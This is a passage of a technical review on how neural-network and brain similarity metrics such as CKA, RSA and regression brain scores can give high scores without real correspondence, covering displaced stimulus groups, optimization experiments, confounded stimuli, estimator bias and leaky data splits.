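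Two causes explain most of the imbalance. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first get more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more directions and makes it less consistent between networks. If two brains compute the same feature in such incompatible ways, neither brain's version predicts the other's, so a model can reach the noise ceiling without having the feature.

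### Moving a group of stimuli

A large component can arise from a very simple change, in which one group of stimuli moves away from the others. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what this does to CKA. Take a centered representation X, leave a fraction ρ of its points in place and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between X and the altered copy approaches

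ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of the points left in place‖² / (average squared norm of all points) · √(participation ratio of X)

In the altered copy, the similarities between stimuli eventually reflect little except which points moved. CKA then measures how strongly the original similarities reflect that same division, which is usually only weakly unless the two groups were already far apart in X.

This can happen without any loss of function. If a flat boundary separates the two groups, one group can move parallel to the boundary or away from it, and the same linear classifier still works with the same margin. Davari and colleagues showed this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They moved all images of one class within the last hidden layer, without crossing any class boundary. CKA with the original layer dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier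 could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but that image had to move much farther.

Replacing linear CKA with a Gaussian-kernel version, which gives most weight to nearby points, did not reliably solve the problem. In a test on artificial data, only a very narrow kernel was unaffected by the move, and Davari and colleagues found such kernels much less informative in general.

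The theorem concerns a score that falls too far, but the same mechanism can raise a score between systems that have nothing in common. Suppose two unrelated representations X and Y both move the same group of stimuli by a distance c. The direction can differ between them, because CKA ignores rotations. Let m be a list with one entry per stimulus that marks who belongs to the group, centered to have mean zero. The similarity tables become

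K′ = K + c² mmᵀ + terms that grow only like c

L′ = L + c² mmᵀ + terms that grow only like c

For large c the shared term c² mmᵀ outweighs everything else, both tables take the same shape, and CKA approaches 1.

A modest shift can be enough to produce a high CKA. Suppose X and Y each consist of 1,000 random points of norm about 1 in 100 dimensions. The squared entries of either table add up to about 11,000, and the products of matching entries add up to about 1,000, so CKA starts at 0.09. Shifting the same 100 points by a distance c in both X and Y adds 8,100c⁴ to each of these sums. With c = 3 and the smaller terms included, the products add up to about 659,000 and the squared entries to about 685,000, which gives a CKA of 0.96.

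| Distance moved by 10% of the points | CKA of X with its own unmoved version | CKA between X and Y, both moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

After a shift of 3, X has a far higher CKA with Y than with the unshifted version of X. X and Y have in common only which 100 stimuli belong to the group, and the arrangement of points within each group is as unrelated as before. NBS also rises, but only from about 0.27 to 0.6.

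The shift needed is small because the remaining variance is spread over many dimensions, and squaring makes many small variances contribute little. Even shifting a single stimulus out of 1,000 by 20 units would bring CKA between X and Y to about 0.90. Any easily detected property could define the shifted group, such as brightness or a broad category like animals.

Davari and colleagues trained a network to raise CKA between all pairs of its own layers while keeping its outputs the same, and gradient descent arrived at a similar solution. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. In a plot of the last hidden layer along its first two principal components, part of a single class had moved far away from all the other images, although the loss did not specify which group to move or in which direction.

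### Dominant images and massive activations

Ordinary training can also produce large shifts. According to CKA, long runs of consecutive layers in very wide or deep image networks have almost identical representations, which show up as a bright block in a chart of all layer pairs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a small number of images.

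Within a block, the first principal component explains most of the variance. As its share approaches 100%, the double sum for CKA reduces to a single term, the squared cosine between the first components of the two layers being compared. Most images had small values along this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network all of these images had blue backgrounds, while in another with the same design but a different random seed they had white backgrounds. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the blue-background photographs did, but plain white images activated them much less.

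Nguyen and colleagues then left out the 10% of test images with the largest values and recomputed CKA. The block disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. The high scores between layers therefore came from how both layers treated a small group of images. Because this group differed between seeds, the same layers had low similarity across networks.

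Many language models have massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few units for particular input tokens (words or pieces of words). These tokens move together along a fixed direction, much like the shifted group in the example. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance, while models without them needed hundreds.

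Two models with massive activations can therefore look alike before anyone has tried to align them. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the larger Qwen3-4B and found a CKA of 0.99 between middle layers, although the models scored 24.5% and 82.9% on a mathematics test. They also projected the small model's internal states to the same width as the large model's and measured the cosine between the two. Masking the few massive dimensions reduced it from 0.88 to 0.29.

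A common precaution is to remove the largest dimensions before scoring. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which examines how language models react to altered input, drops the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA. This works when the variance is concentrated in single units, as it is with massive activations. It is a much weaker defense against optimization, because a network could spread one large direction evenly over 1,000 units, and dropping five would remove only 0.5% of its variance. The remaining components also keep their unequal weights. In the earlier example, removing the component with variance 80 leaves variances of 10, 5 and 5, and the component with variance 10 accounts for two thirds of the new CKA.

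### When variance is a fair guide to importance

One argument for weighting by variance is that large components often matter. In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the easy feature influences the output, and the network that computes both features resembles the easy-only network because both compute the easy feature. Counting all directions equally would cause a different error. The output of the two-feature network depends on only two directions of its last hidden layer, so the metric would mostly compare noise.

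The link between CKA and linear readouts, described earlier, helps show when squaring the variances is justified. Harvey and colleagues assume a penalty on large weights, under which the best readout of a target that follows component i has a strength proportional to aᵢ. A component with variance 80 then gives a signal 16 times as strong as one with variance 5, and multiplying the signals from two systems raises the ratio to 256. If the penalty instead applies to the readout unit's activity, the same derivation gives CCA, which counts all components equally.

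CKA's weighting therefore suits a later stage that is limited to weak connections, especially if noise in that stage would drown out a weak signal. If that stage has already learned large weights for a low-variance component, as in the network with the hard feature, the component's variance is a poor measure of its importance.

Variance matters more when the later stage has not been trained yet. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that differences in variance affect which features a model uses in a new classification task. Matching the large components could therefore be worthwhile for a network that someone will later retrain.

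The evidence on the largest dimensions is mixed. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined units in the last layers of language models that take extreme values for most inputs, and found that they help the model predict frequent words. Centering removes the constant part of these values, so CKA counts only their variation. Yang and colleagues trained the small Qwen model to match the large one's internal states. Its final mathematics score was 11.3%, and masking the massive dimensions in the loss lowered it to 5.6%. Both results were well below the score before training, so the dimensions had some use, but matching them did not give the small model the larger one's skill. In image networks, Nguyen and colleagues penalized any first component that exceeded 20% of the variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy did not suffer, though they caution that the penalty may have had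 other effects.

These arguments for variance weighting all rely on networks that acquired their large components by learning a task. A similarity loss can create a large component that has no use. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to some direction, shifting any group of stimuli along it doesn't change the network's output. In the example with 1,000 points, if the target's group is already shifted by 3 units, shifting the same group equally in the network would raise CKA from 0.02 to 0.96.

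## What does gradient descent produce when it maximizes a similarity score?

Most of the misleading scores so far came from changes a person chose, such as replacing one component with noise or moving a group of stimuli. Gradient descent might instead reach a high score by matching the target properly. Cloos and colleagues tested this on random matrices, and Davari and colleagues on trained networks.

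### Starting from random numbers

Cloos and colleagues used recordings from five experiments on monkeys, arranging each set as a matrix Y. Where activity changed over time, each row is one time bin of one trial or condition. They filled a second matrix X of the same shape with random Gaussian numbers and computed its similarity score with Y. They calculated how a small change in each entry of X would affect the score, adjusted all the entries to raise it, and repeated this until the score reached a fixed threshold near 1. For regression, they also differentiated through the fitting of the linear map, so each step accounted for how the map would change.

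As the score rose, they tested what X encoded. They trained a linear decoder on some rows of X to predict an experimental variable and measured its accuracy on the other rows. The decoder did not influence X.

| Brain area | Rows × columns | Variable decoded | Regression score of random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 1,080 × 448 | attend to color or motion | 0.42 |
| Frontal eye field | 462 × 278 | attend to color or motion | 0.60 |
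| Motor cortex | 3,910 × 141 | reach direction (8) | 0.04 |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 3,200 × 168 | object category (8) | 0.05 |
| Early visual cortex (V1 and V2) | 270 × 205 | texture or noise image | 0.76 |

The last column gives the average score of random numbers under regression with no penalty and no held-out rows. This average equals the number of columns divided by one less than the number of rows. On the frontal eye field data, the score therefore starts at about 0.60, when X contains no information about the experiment.

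In the prefrontal and frontal eye field experiments, monkeys watched colored moving dots, and a cue told them whether to report the color or the direction of motion. This cue, or context, is the variable in the table. Even when CKA with the frontal eye field data was close to 1, decoding of the context remained worse than from the recordings. The same was true of unpenalized regression.

A ridge penalty and cross-validation did not reliably prevent this. Cloos and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on the same data and scored each fit on held-out conditions. At some strengths, X again reached a score near 1 without encoding the task variables as well as the recordings did. Cross-validation protects against overfitting the linear map, but the optimizer can still adjust every row of X, including those held out of the regression fit, to raise the held-out score. Researchers who train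 a network on a cross-validated regression score face the same problem unless they keep some stimuli out of training altogether.

### No common threshold for a good score

To find out what counts as a good score, Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which decoding accuracy from X had risen 90% of the way from chance to the accuracy achieved on the recordings. For example, if chance was 50% and a decoder reached 90% on the recordings, decoding from X would have to reach 86%. On the prefrontal data, this threshold ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across the six metrics they tested. The threshold also varied between datasets for the same metric. An angular Procrustes score above about 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal data, while the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8.

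A fixed stopping rule, such as training until the score reaches 0.7, could therefore be stricter than necessary for one brain area and too lenient for another. The two experiments used similar tasks and decoded the same variable, so task difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Neural data can get a moderately high similarity score even after losing all information about what the monkey saw or did. Cloos and colleagues averaged the recorded activity over all conditions, which left each neuron with a time course but removed every difference between conditions, and compared the result with the original recordings. They describe the averaged data as a strong baseline. When they scored recurrent networks that had learned the two dot tasks, the metrics disagreed about whether the networks beat this baseline.

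Some of the optimized matrices had the opposite fault, with variables that were easier to decode than those in the recordings. The optimizer may have copied the signal and left out the noise. Cloos and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by removing low-variance components from the prefrontal recordings. Decoding of the context improved slightly, but it stayed below the accuracy they got from a matrix with an angular Procrustes score of 0.9. They suspect a more complicated form of denoising but leave the question open. Because these matrices differed from the recordings in a way that made decoding easier, good decoding doesn't prove that X has copied the target.

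The decoder is linear, so it would miss a variable that X encoded nonlinearly. The frontal eye field data also have only 42 conditions, which leaves few examples for training and testing the decoder at each time step.

### Large components come first

Cloos and colleagues suspected that the missing variables lay in small principal components. In the recordings, a decoder needed at least several components to recover everything about the task. To see when X acquired each component, they fitted a linear map from X to that component of the target at every stage and measured how much of the component's variance the map explained.

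The experiments began with an artificial target that had two components and imitated neural activity under six conditions. When the components had equal variance, the optimized dataset X captured both at about the same rate under every metric. As the second component's variance decreased, optimizing the angular Procrustes score still captured it fairly early, but optimizing CKA or linear regression captured it only when the score was already high.

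On the monkey data, X also captured the highest-variance component first, at the lowest score, and the others later. In the prefrontal data, X had to reach a much higher score under CKA than under angular Procrustes before it captured a component with 1% of the variance.

The gradient helps explain the difference. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ as before. The gradient of the logarithm of CKA with respect to X is

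2 · (L / tr(KL) − K / tr(K²)) · X

Multiplying X by L amplifies each pattern that X shares with the target, in proportion to its variance in the target. The second term limits the growth of patterns that are already strong in X. If two patterns are equally present in X at the start, and one has 16 times the variance of the other in the target, it therefore gets 16 times the push. The gradient does not amplify a pattern that is absent from X.

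Normalized Bures similarity (NBS), on which the angular Procrustes score depends, behaves differently from CKA when a component's strength is near zero. Suppose the target again has components with variances 80, 10, 5 and 5, and X contains only the first, with a strength of √80, or about 8.9. If we add one of the smallest components to X in an unused direction, with a strength of ε, the numerator of NBS grows by √5 · ε and that of CKA by only 5ε². With ε = 0.1, NBS rises by 0.0024 and CKA by 0.000008. Near such a point, CKA has almost no slope toward the missing component, so a network with a competing task loss could easily stay there, with a CKA of 0.988.

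Random starting numbers contain a little of every component, so the optimizer doesn't get stuck completely. Its speed depends partly on the method. Cloos and colleagues used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately and can speed up progress where the slope is shallow. They acknowledge that their experiments mix the behavior of the optimizer with that of the metric. A CKA of exactly 1 would leave every variable intact, so the failures occur at scores slightly below 1, where a different optimizer or starting point might recover the variables in a different order. But the metric alone determines how much can be missing at a given score, as the earlier formulas for corrupted components show.

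A control experiment suggests that the order in which X acquires components depends little on what the recordings contain. Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data whose components had the same variances, and X acquired each component at a score close to that for the real data. The optimizer acquires large components first, whether they carry the monkey's decision or noise. It therefore picks up a variable early if that variable lies in a large component of the dataset, regardless of the variable's importance.

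### Which scores rise together

A researcher who optimizes one metric may hope that a second one will confirm the result. That check is informative only if the first score can be high while the second is low. Cloos and colleagues mapped the possible combinations by choosing a target value for each of two metrics and adjusting X to reduce

|score A − target A| + |score B − target B|

They repeated this for a grid of targets and recorded every pair of scores that X passed through. The outer edge of these paths approximates the boundary of the possible score pairs. Any pair the search reached is possible, but a pair it missed may also be possible and just hard for the optimizer to find.

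| Metrics compared on the frontal eye field data | Combinations found |
|---|---|
| Angular Procrustes and CKA | high Procrustes came with high CKA, but not the reverse |
| Angular Procrustes and unpenalized regression | high Procrustes came with high regression, but not the reverse |
| Angular Procrustes and cross-validated ridge regression | independent |

The second row holds for any dataset, because regression can use the best rotation and scaling as its linear map, or find a better one. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 corresponds to an NBS of 0.988, so the rotation alone explains 0.988², or about 98%, of the target's variance. By contrast, a regression score of 0.9 was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. The first row depends on the variances in the data, as the earlier example with 900 small components showed.

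CKA is a weak check on a network trained to reduce Procrustes distance, at least for data like these, because CKA will usually rise as the distance falls. Procrustes distance is a stricter check on a network trained to raise CKA.

Cloos and colleagues compared CKA with a closely related version of RSA, which takes Euclidean distances and measures the cosine between the two RDMs, and found that a high score on one did not imply a high score on the other. When they centered the RDMs before taking the cosine, the two metrics became equivalent. RSA with an ordinary correlation between RDMs was also mostly independent of CKA. Their software collects about 100 similarity measures from 14 packages, including at least 12 variants of CKA, so reporting that a network was trained on "RSA" or "CKA" doesn't fully specify the target.

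### Redrawing the similarity map of a trained network

The matrices in these experiments had no function to preserve, but Davari and colleagues started with networks that could already classify images. They asked whether CKA could change while the networks' behavior stayed the same. They targeted the CKA map, a table of the CKA between every pair of layers in one network. Researchers often use these maps to judge how a network organizes its processing, such as whether many of its layers do much the same thing.

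The loss had two parts:

total loss = distillation loss + λ × Σᵢⱼ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)

The distillation loss penalizes the network for outputs that differ from those of the original. M is the network's current CKA map, and T is the map the experimenter wants. The function ln cosh acts like half the squared difference when M and T are close and like the absolute difference when they are far apart. Davari and colleagues initially set λ to 500. During training, the program multiplied λ by 0.8 if validation accuracy fell by more than a set tolerance and divided it by 0.8 otherwise, so the network was pushed toward T as strongly as its accuracy allowed.

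The main experiments used a small convolutional network trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 photographs. Another 30 epochs were enough to change its map. The table gives test accuracy in percent for three desired maps. The two Gaussian kernel rows use different kernel widths, given as multiples of the median distance between responses.

| Network and metric | Original | First and last layers similar | All layers similar | All layers dissimilar |
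|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, Gaussian CKA (0.8) | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Convolutional, Gaussian CKA (0.4) | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Vision transformer, CKA | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Raising similarity never reduced accuracy by more than 0.6 points, whereas lowering similarity sometimes reduced accuracy by several points. The small drop from raising it matters more for a similarity loss. In ordinary networks, CKA scores between the first and last layers are low, which earlier studies took as a sign of successive stages of processing. Here the scores between early and late layers became high, but the network still classified images almost as well as before.

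The optimizer could also produce maps with no scientific meaning. Davari and colleagues used pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword as target maps. The CKA maps closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. They allowed only a small loss of accuracy, and allowing a larger loss made the maps look more like the pictures.

In a more practical test, Davari and colleagues trained wide networks to have the map of a thin one. The maps of wide networks tend to contain the blocks of similar layers described earlier. In one family of convolutional networks, the thin version had an accuracy of 85.9%, and a version ten times as wide had 92.3%. After the wide network was trained to match the thin network's map, its accuracy was still 92.0%, so it kept nearly all of its advantage without the blocks. Someone who saw only the new map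 could easily mistake the wide network for a thin one.

These changes also appeared on unfamiliar images. For another family, ResNet-34, Davari and colleagues recomputed the maps on microscope scans of lymph nodes, which look nothing like the training photographs. The wide networks' maps still resembled the thin network's map. In a separate test, they gave the small convolutional networks photographs with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions. The original network and the version with all layers similar both averaged 66.0% accuracy. Judging by average accuracy, the behavior stayed much the same on inputs that the distillation loss never covered.

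### The solution that the optimizer found

In the network with all layers similar, the optimizer had displaced the responses to some images from a single class, as described earlier. Responses along the first principal component ranged from roughly −40 to 40 before the change, and those to the displaced images reached about 150 afterwards.

CKA between two layers rises if the same images lie far from the rest in both layers, just as it did for the two unrelated sets of 1,000 points. Raising the score this way requires much less change to the network than making an early layer compute what a late one does, or the reverse.

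The outcome fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the optimizer changed the score without a corresponding change in what people use it to infer. It also fits the weak form, because accuracy hardly fell. A plot of the first two components was enough to reveal the displaced images, which the score alone did not show. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA in general, but they advise caution, especially when nobody knows how a network was trained, as with many downloaded models.

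### From these experiments to training on a brain

Neither set of experiments trains a network to match a brain. The matrix X for the frontal eye field data has about 128,000 entries, and the optimizer can adjust each one separately. A network has to produce its responses from images using one set of weights, and also perform a task. These constraints might rule out many of the matrices that scored well without encoding the context.

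However, the task may rule out little if the network has enough units, as the digit network with the elephant picture showed. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed function, adding units widens the range of possible RSA scores with a given target until it reaches limits that are the same for every function.

Such a proof shows that high-scoring networks exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A small experiment by Theiss and colleagues suggests that ordinary training can produce very different geometries. They trained networks with two hidden units on XOR, a task in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. From different random starting weights, gradient descent solved the task in six distinct ways, which fell into two families. The similarity tables of networks from opposite families were almost uncorrelated. If the target resembled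 one family, a similarity loss could steer training toward that family without changing performance on the four inputs.

The CKA maps also differ from brain training because Davari and colleagues compared layers within one network, so the optimizer could change both sides of each comparison and create a displaced group in both. Brain recordings stay fixed, so displacing a group in the network can raise the score only if the recordings already contain a large component that separates some stimuli from the others. This shortcut raises the score less when the variance of the recordings is spread more evenly.

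Similarity and performance may be harder to separate than these experiments suggest. *The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* reports on more than 60 large vision models trained with a term that either promoted or suppressed similarity to a reference. The references included pretrained networks and brain responses. Models trained to minimize similarity did worse at their task. The last column of the accuracy table is consistent with this result for two of the metrics and for the vision transformer. But this doesn't imply that increasing similarity improves performance. A network may have to give up features needed for the task to avoid resembling a good reference, but it can become more similar by adding features that are irrelevant to the task.

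Such additions may make a network more sensitive to noise in its weights, which tests of accuracy miss. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues calculated how much random noise increases the expected error. Noise in the input adds an error that depends only on the network's overall input-output function, so it is the same for two networks with the same function, however much their hidden responses differ. Noise in the weights adds an error that grows with the size of the hidden responses and the readout weights, and this error is smallest only when both are as small as the task allows.

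Davari and colleagues used corrupted photographs to test the first kind of robustness, on which a manipulated network can do as well as the original. They did not test the second. If a group of images is displaced by a distance c, independent noise of size σ in the next layer's weights disturbs the input to each unit in that layer by an extra σc for those images. The displacement is harmless only while the weights stay exactly orthogonal to it. Braun and colleagues saw a similar effect in their digit networks. After they added hidden units with no outgoing connections, random noise in the weights raised the error faster than in the original networks.

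## Can stimuli, sample size or noise produce a high score without correspondence?

In the last section, an optimizer produced high scores by changing the responses. Two systems can also score high without optimization while responding to quite different things, because of the choice of stimuli, their small number, or slow drifts in the recordings.

### Features that vary together

Suppose one system responds only to whether a thing is an animal, and another only to how big it is. A researcher shows both a cat, a rabbit, a truck and a bus. Each system groups the cat with the rabbit and the truck with the bus, so the two RDMs are identical, and RSA and CKA both equal 1. If the researcher replaces the rabbit with a horse and the bus with a bicycle, animals are no longer always small. CKA falls to 0 and the RSA correlation to −0.5, although neither system has changed.

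Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the misleading match a mimic effect and the dependence on the stimulus set a modulation effect. To produce both in image networks, they trained one copy of VGG-16, a convolutional network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and other copies on photographs in which the position of a single altered pixel indicated the class. These other copies learned to rely on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was missing. The network trained on ordinary photographs ignored it.

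In one version, a search program arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between classes. With the pixel present, the pixel-reading networks' RSA score with the ordinary network was about the same as a second ordinary network's would be. The score was much lower when the distances between positions were unrelated or inversely related to the class distances. Without the pixel, the score was low in every version.

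Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the test with recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects.

| Target | Images and categories | Cue | Basis for the cue's positions | RSA score of cue-reading networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | CIFAR-10, 10 categories | one pixel | the target's class distances | near the noise ceiling |
| Macaque IT | 3,200 images, 8 categories | 5 × 5 patch | the target's class distances | matched ordinary networks |
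| Human IT | 910 images, 6 categories | one pixel | the category tree | matched ordinary networks |

The human comparison is the most worrying because Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels without using the brain data. They followed only the between-category structure of the image set, putting the pixels for people and animals close together and those for faces closer still. Placing the pixels at random gave a significantly lower score. Any feature that follows the same category tree, such as color or texture, could produce a similar match.

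These experiments show that a high RSA score can't rule out a shortcut, but not that ordinary networks match the brain by using one. The monkeys and people saw the images without the added cue, so the brains and networks were not responding to quite the same stimuli. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether existing datasets contain such confounds.

One response is to use richer stimulus sets, which the modulation effect supports, since a feature that mimics the target on one set will often fail to do so on another. Dujmović and colleagues recommend more varied datasets, experiments that change one feature at a time, and "controversial" stimuli, designed so that competing models predict different responses. But adding more photographs of the same kind may not help. If most animals in a photo collection are small, most will be small in the held-out photographs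 too, so cross-validation won't reveal the confound. Researchers have to suspect that two features are confounded before they can separate them.

A philosophical reply is that a representation consists only of the relations between its states, so two systems with the same RDM do represent the stimuli alike. On that view, the animal system and the size system represent the cat, rabbit, truck and bus alike, but a researcher still couldn't conclude that they would do the same for a horse.

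### More units than stimuli

Standard CKA can also be high when the responses are random numbers. Every stimulus resembles itself, so the diagonals of the similarity tables K and L are positive in any system. When there are many units and few stimuli, the random similarities between different stimuli are small in comparison, so the score mostly compares the two diagonals.

A made-up example with four stimuli shows the effect. The table gives the cat's row for two systems. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order.

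| | Cat | Horse | Bicycle | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| L | 9 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| K, debiased | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| L, debiased | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

For standard CKA, the products of matching entries in K and L add up to 81 + 4 + 8 + 15 = 108, where the 81 comes from the diagonal. The squared entries add up to 110 for K and 114 for L, so CKA is 108/√(110 × 114), or 0.96.

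The debiased estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues took over from earlier work in statistics, first sets both diagonals to zero. It then centers the remaining entries with a formula that allows for the missing diagonal:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)), for i ≠ j

Here n is the number of stimuli, rᵢ is the sum of row i, and t is the sum of the whole table, both without the diagonal. In the example each row sums to −9 and the table to −36, so the formula adds 4.5 + 4.5 − 6 = 3 to every entry off the diagonal. In the new tables, the products 1, −1 and 0 cancel, so the numerator of the usual CKA ratio is zero. Debiased CKA is therefore 0, meaning it detects no correspondence in which stimuli the two systems represent as alike. Unlike standard CKA, debiased CKA can be negative.

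Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how far this bias affects comparisons with brains. They give an approximation for the standard score of two independent random matrices with P₁ and P₂ units, which simplifies to

CKA ≈ √[ P₁/(P₁ + n + 1) × P₂/(P₂ + n + 1) ]

Standard CKA approaches 1 as both systems gain many more units than there are stimuli. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 stimuli and 1,024 units with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 units. According to the formula, standard CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any size.

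The bias can also change which brain area appears to match a network best. In the brain scans that Murphy and colleagues used, three people viewed 720 images. The primary visual cortex (V1) had 997 voxels on average, and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. If the voxel responses and the activations of a very wide network layer were random numbers, V1 would score 0.76 and the face area 0.37. A researcher might conclude that the layer resembles V1 more, even though the scores differ only because V1 has more voxels.

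Murphy and colleagues then used real responses from two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. They shuffled the brain data so that each image was paired with the brain's response to a different image. After shuffling, standard CKA was only slightly lower for the brain scans and no lower for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. For the correctly ordered data, it was small but positive for the scans and zero for MEG, though they think better preprocessing or more data might reveal a match in MEG. Only debiased CKA showed early visual areas matching early layers and later areas matching later ones.

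They suggest that standard CKA partly reflects the general structure of neural data. A short calculation shows one way this can happen. Shuffling the stimuli moves entries along the diagonal but never off it, and the average over all possible shuffles is

average CKA after shuffling = √(PR(X) × PR(Y)) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio. In the example with four stimuli this average is 0.96, the same as the score in the correct order. Two systems can therefore get a high standard CKA just because both spread their variance over many directions.

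Debiasing removes only the contribution of the diagonal. Confounded stimuli can still give the animal and size systems a high debiased score, because the two systems agree off the diagonal. Two systems that displace the same group of stimuli can get a high debiased score for the same reason.

### Untrained and memorizing networks

Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with two baselines that had learned nothing useful. One was trained on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorize, and the other had random weights and no training. Averaged over five random seeds, the normal network's early layers had a relatively high CKA with the early layers of both baselines.

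The filters in those layers looked drastically different, but that alone is weak evidence, because CKA ignores rotations and rotating a set of filters also changes how they look. Davari and colleagues got stronger evidence by training linear classifiers on the layers' responses, which confirmed that the three networks' features were not equally useful.

The scores are probably high because an early convolutional layer changes an image only locally. Photographs with similar colors in similar places will produce similar responses under almost any filters. The untrained network's score measures how much similarity comes from the images and the architecture. If a trained network has a CKA of 0.6 with some target and an untrained copy has 0.5, training has added only 0.1. The memorizing network's score measures how much of a gain comes from training that taught nothing general about the images.

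### Sentence position, length and leaky splits

Untrained networks have also scored surprisingly well against brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of these recordings, using regression scores, which this field often calls brain scores. The best model, GPT2-XL, accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted the recordings better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain also predicts upcoming words. They took the untrained models' good scores as evidence that the transformer architecture itself makes computations more brain-like.

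*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the same recordings, focusing mainly on two brain-scanning experiments in which people read short passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighboring sentences from its passage in the training set. Brain activity drifts slowly, so neighboring scans resemble each other whatever the sentences say. This similarity can help a regression predict the test scans if the model's responses to nearby sentences are also similar.

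To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no information about language. Sentences in the same passage got similar values, especially if they were close together, and sentences in different passages got unrelated values. With random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. Some of this shared variance may be linguistic, because sentences in the same passage also share a topic.

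The ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed with contiguous splits, which hold out whole passages. The middle layers did best instead of the early and late ones, and layer scores under the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second. Leaky splits therefore changed which layers looked brain-like as well as how high they scored.

Using contiguous splits, Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of the variance explained by untrained GPT2-XL in one experiment and all of it in the other. The untrained model encodes length because its nonlinearity gives every word's representation a small positive average, so summing the representations of all the words in a sentence produces a larger total for longer sentences. It encodes position because the architecture adds a fixed pattern of numbers for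 each place in the text.

For the trained model, they added more complex features one group at a time and measured how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance the features accounted for.

| Features included so far | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Fixed representations of single words | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Word senses, such as a computer mouse or a rodent | 86.2% | 92.5% |
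| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Training mostly added information about individual words, and little that requires combining words in context. GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in held-out scans before any correction for noise, so all of these contributions were small in absolute terms.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more than 40 models. With contiguous splits, the link between next-word prediction and brain scores was no longer significant among models that use context. Position and word rate, plus fixed word representations for the passages, accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in each dataset.

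Scores also depended on how the researchers summarized a model's responses to a sentence. Using only the response to the last token favored models that process text from left to right over models that process it in both directions. With this method, the left-to-right model scored significantly higher in 51.1% of pairwise comparisons on the passage data, but the figure was below 10% when the researchers averaged or summed the responses over the sentence.

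### How far the language critique reaches

A neuroscientist who reviewed an earlier version of that paper in *Open reviews* (2025) agreed that random splits undermine those results, but warned readers against dismissing the whole field, because many other studies had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. The reviewer also called the three datasets unusual, with few participants and mostly artificial text, and cited a study of about 100 people that found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores. In the published paper, Hadidi and colleagues checked 28 studies that used other recordings and found random splits in only one. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

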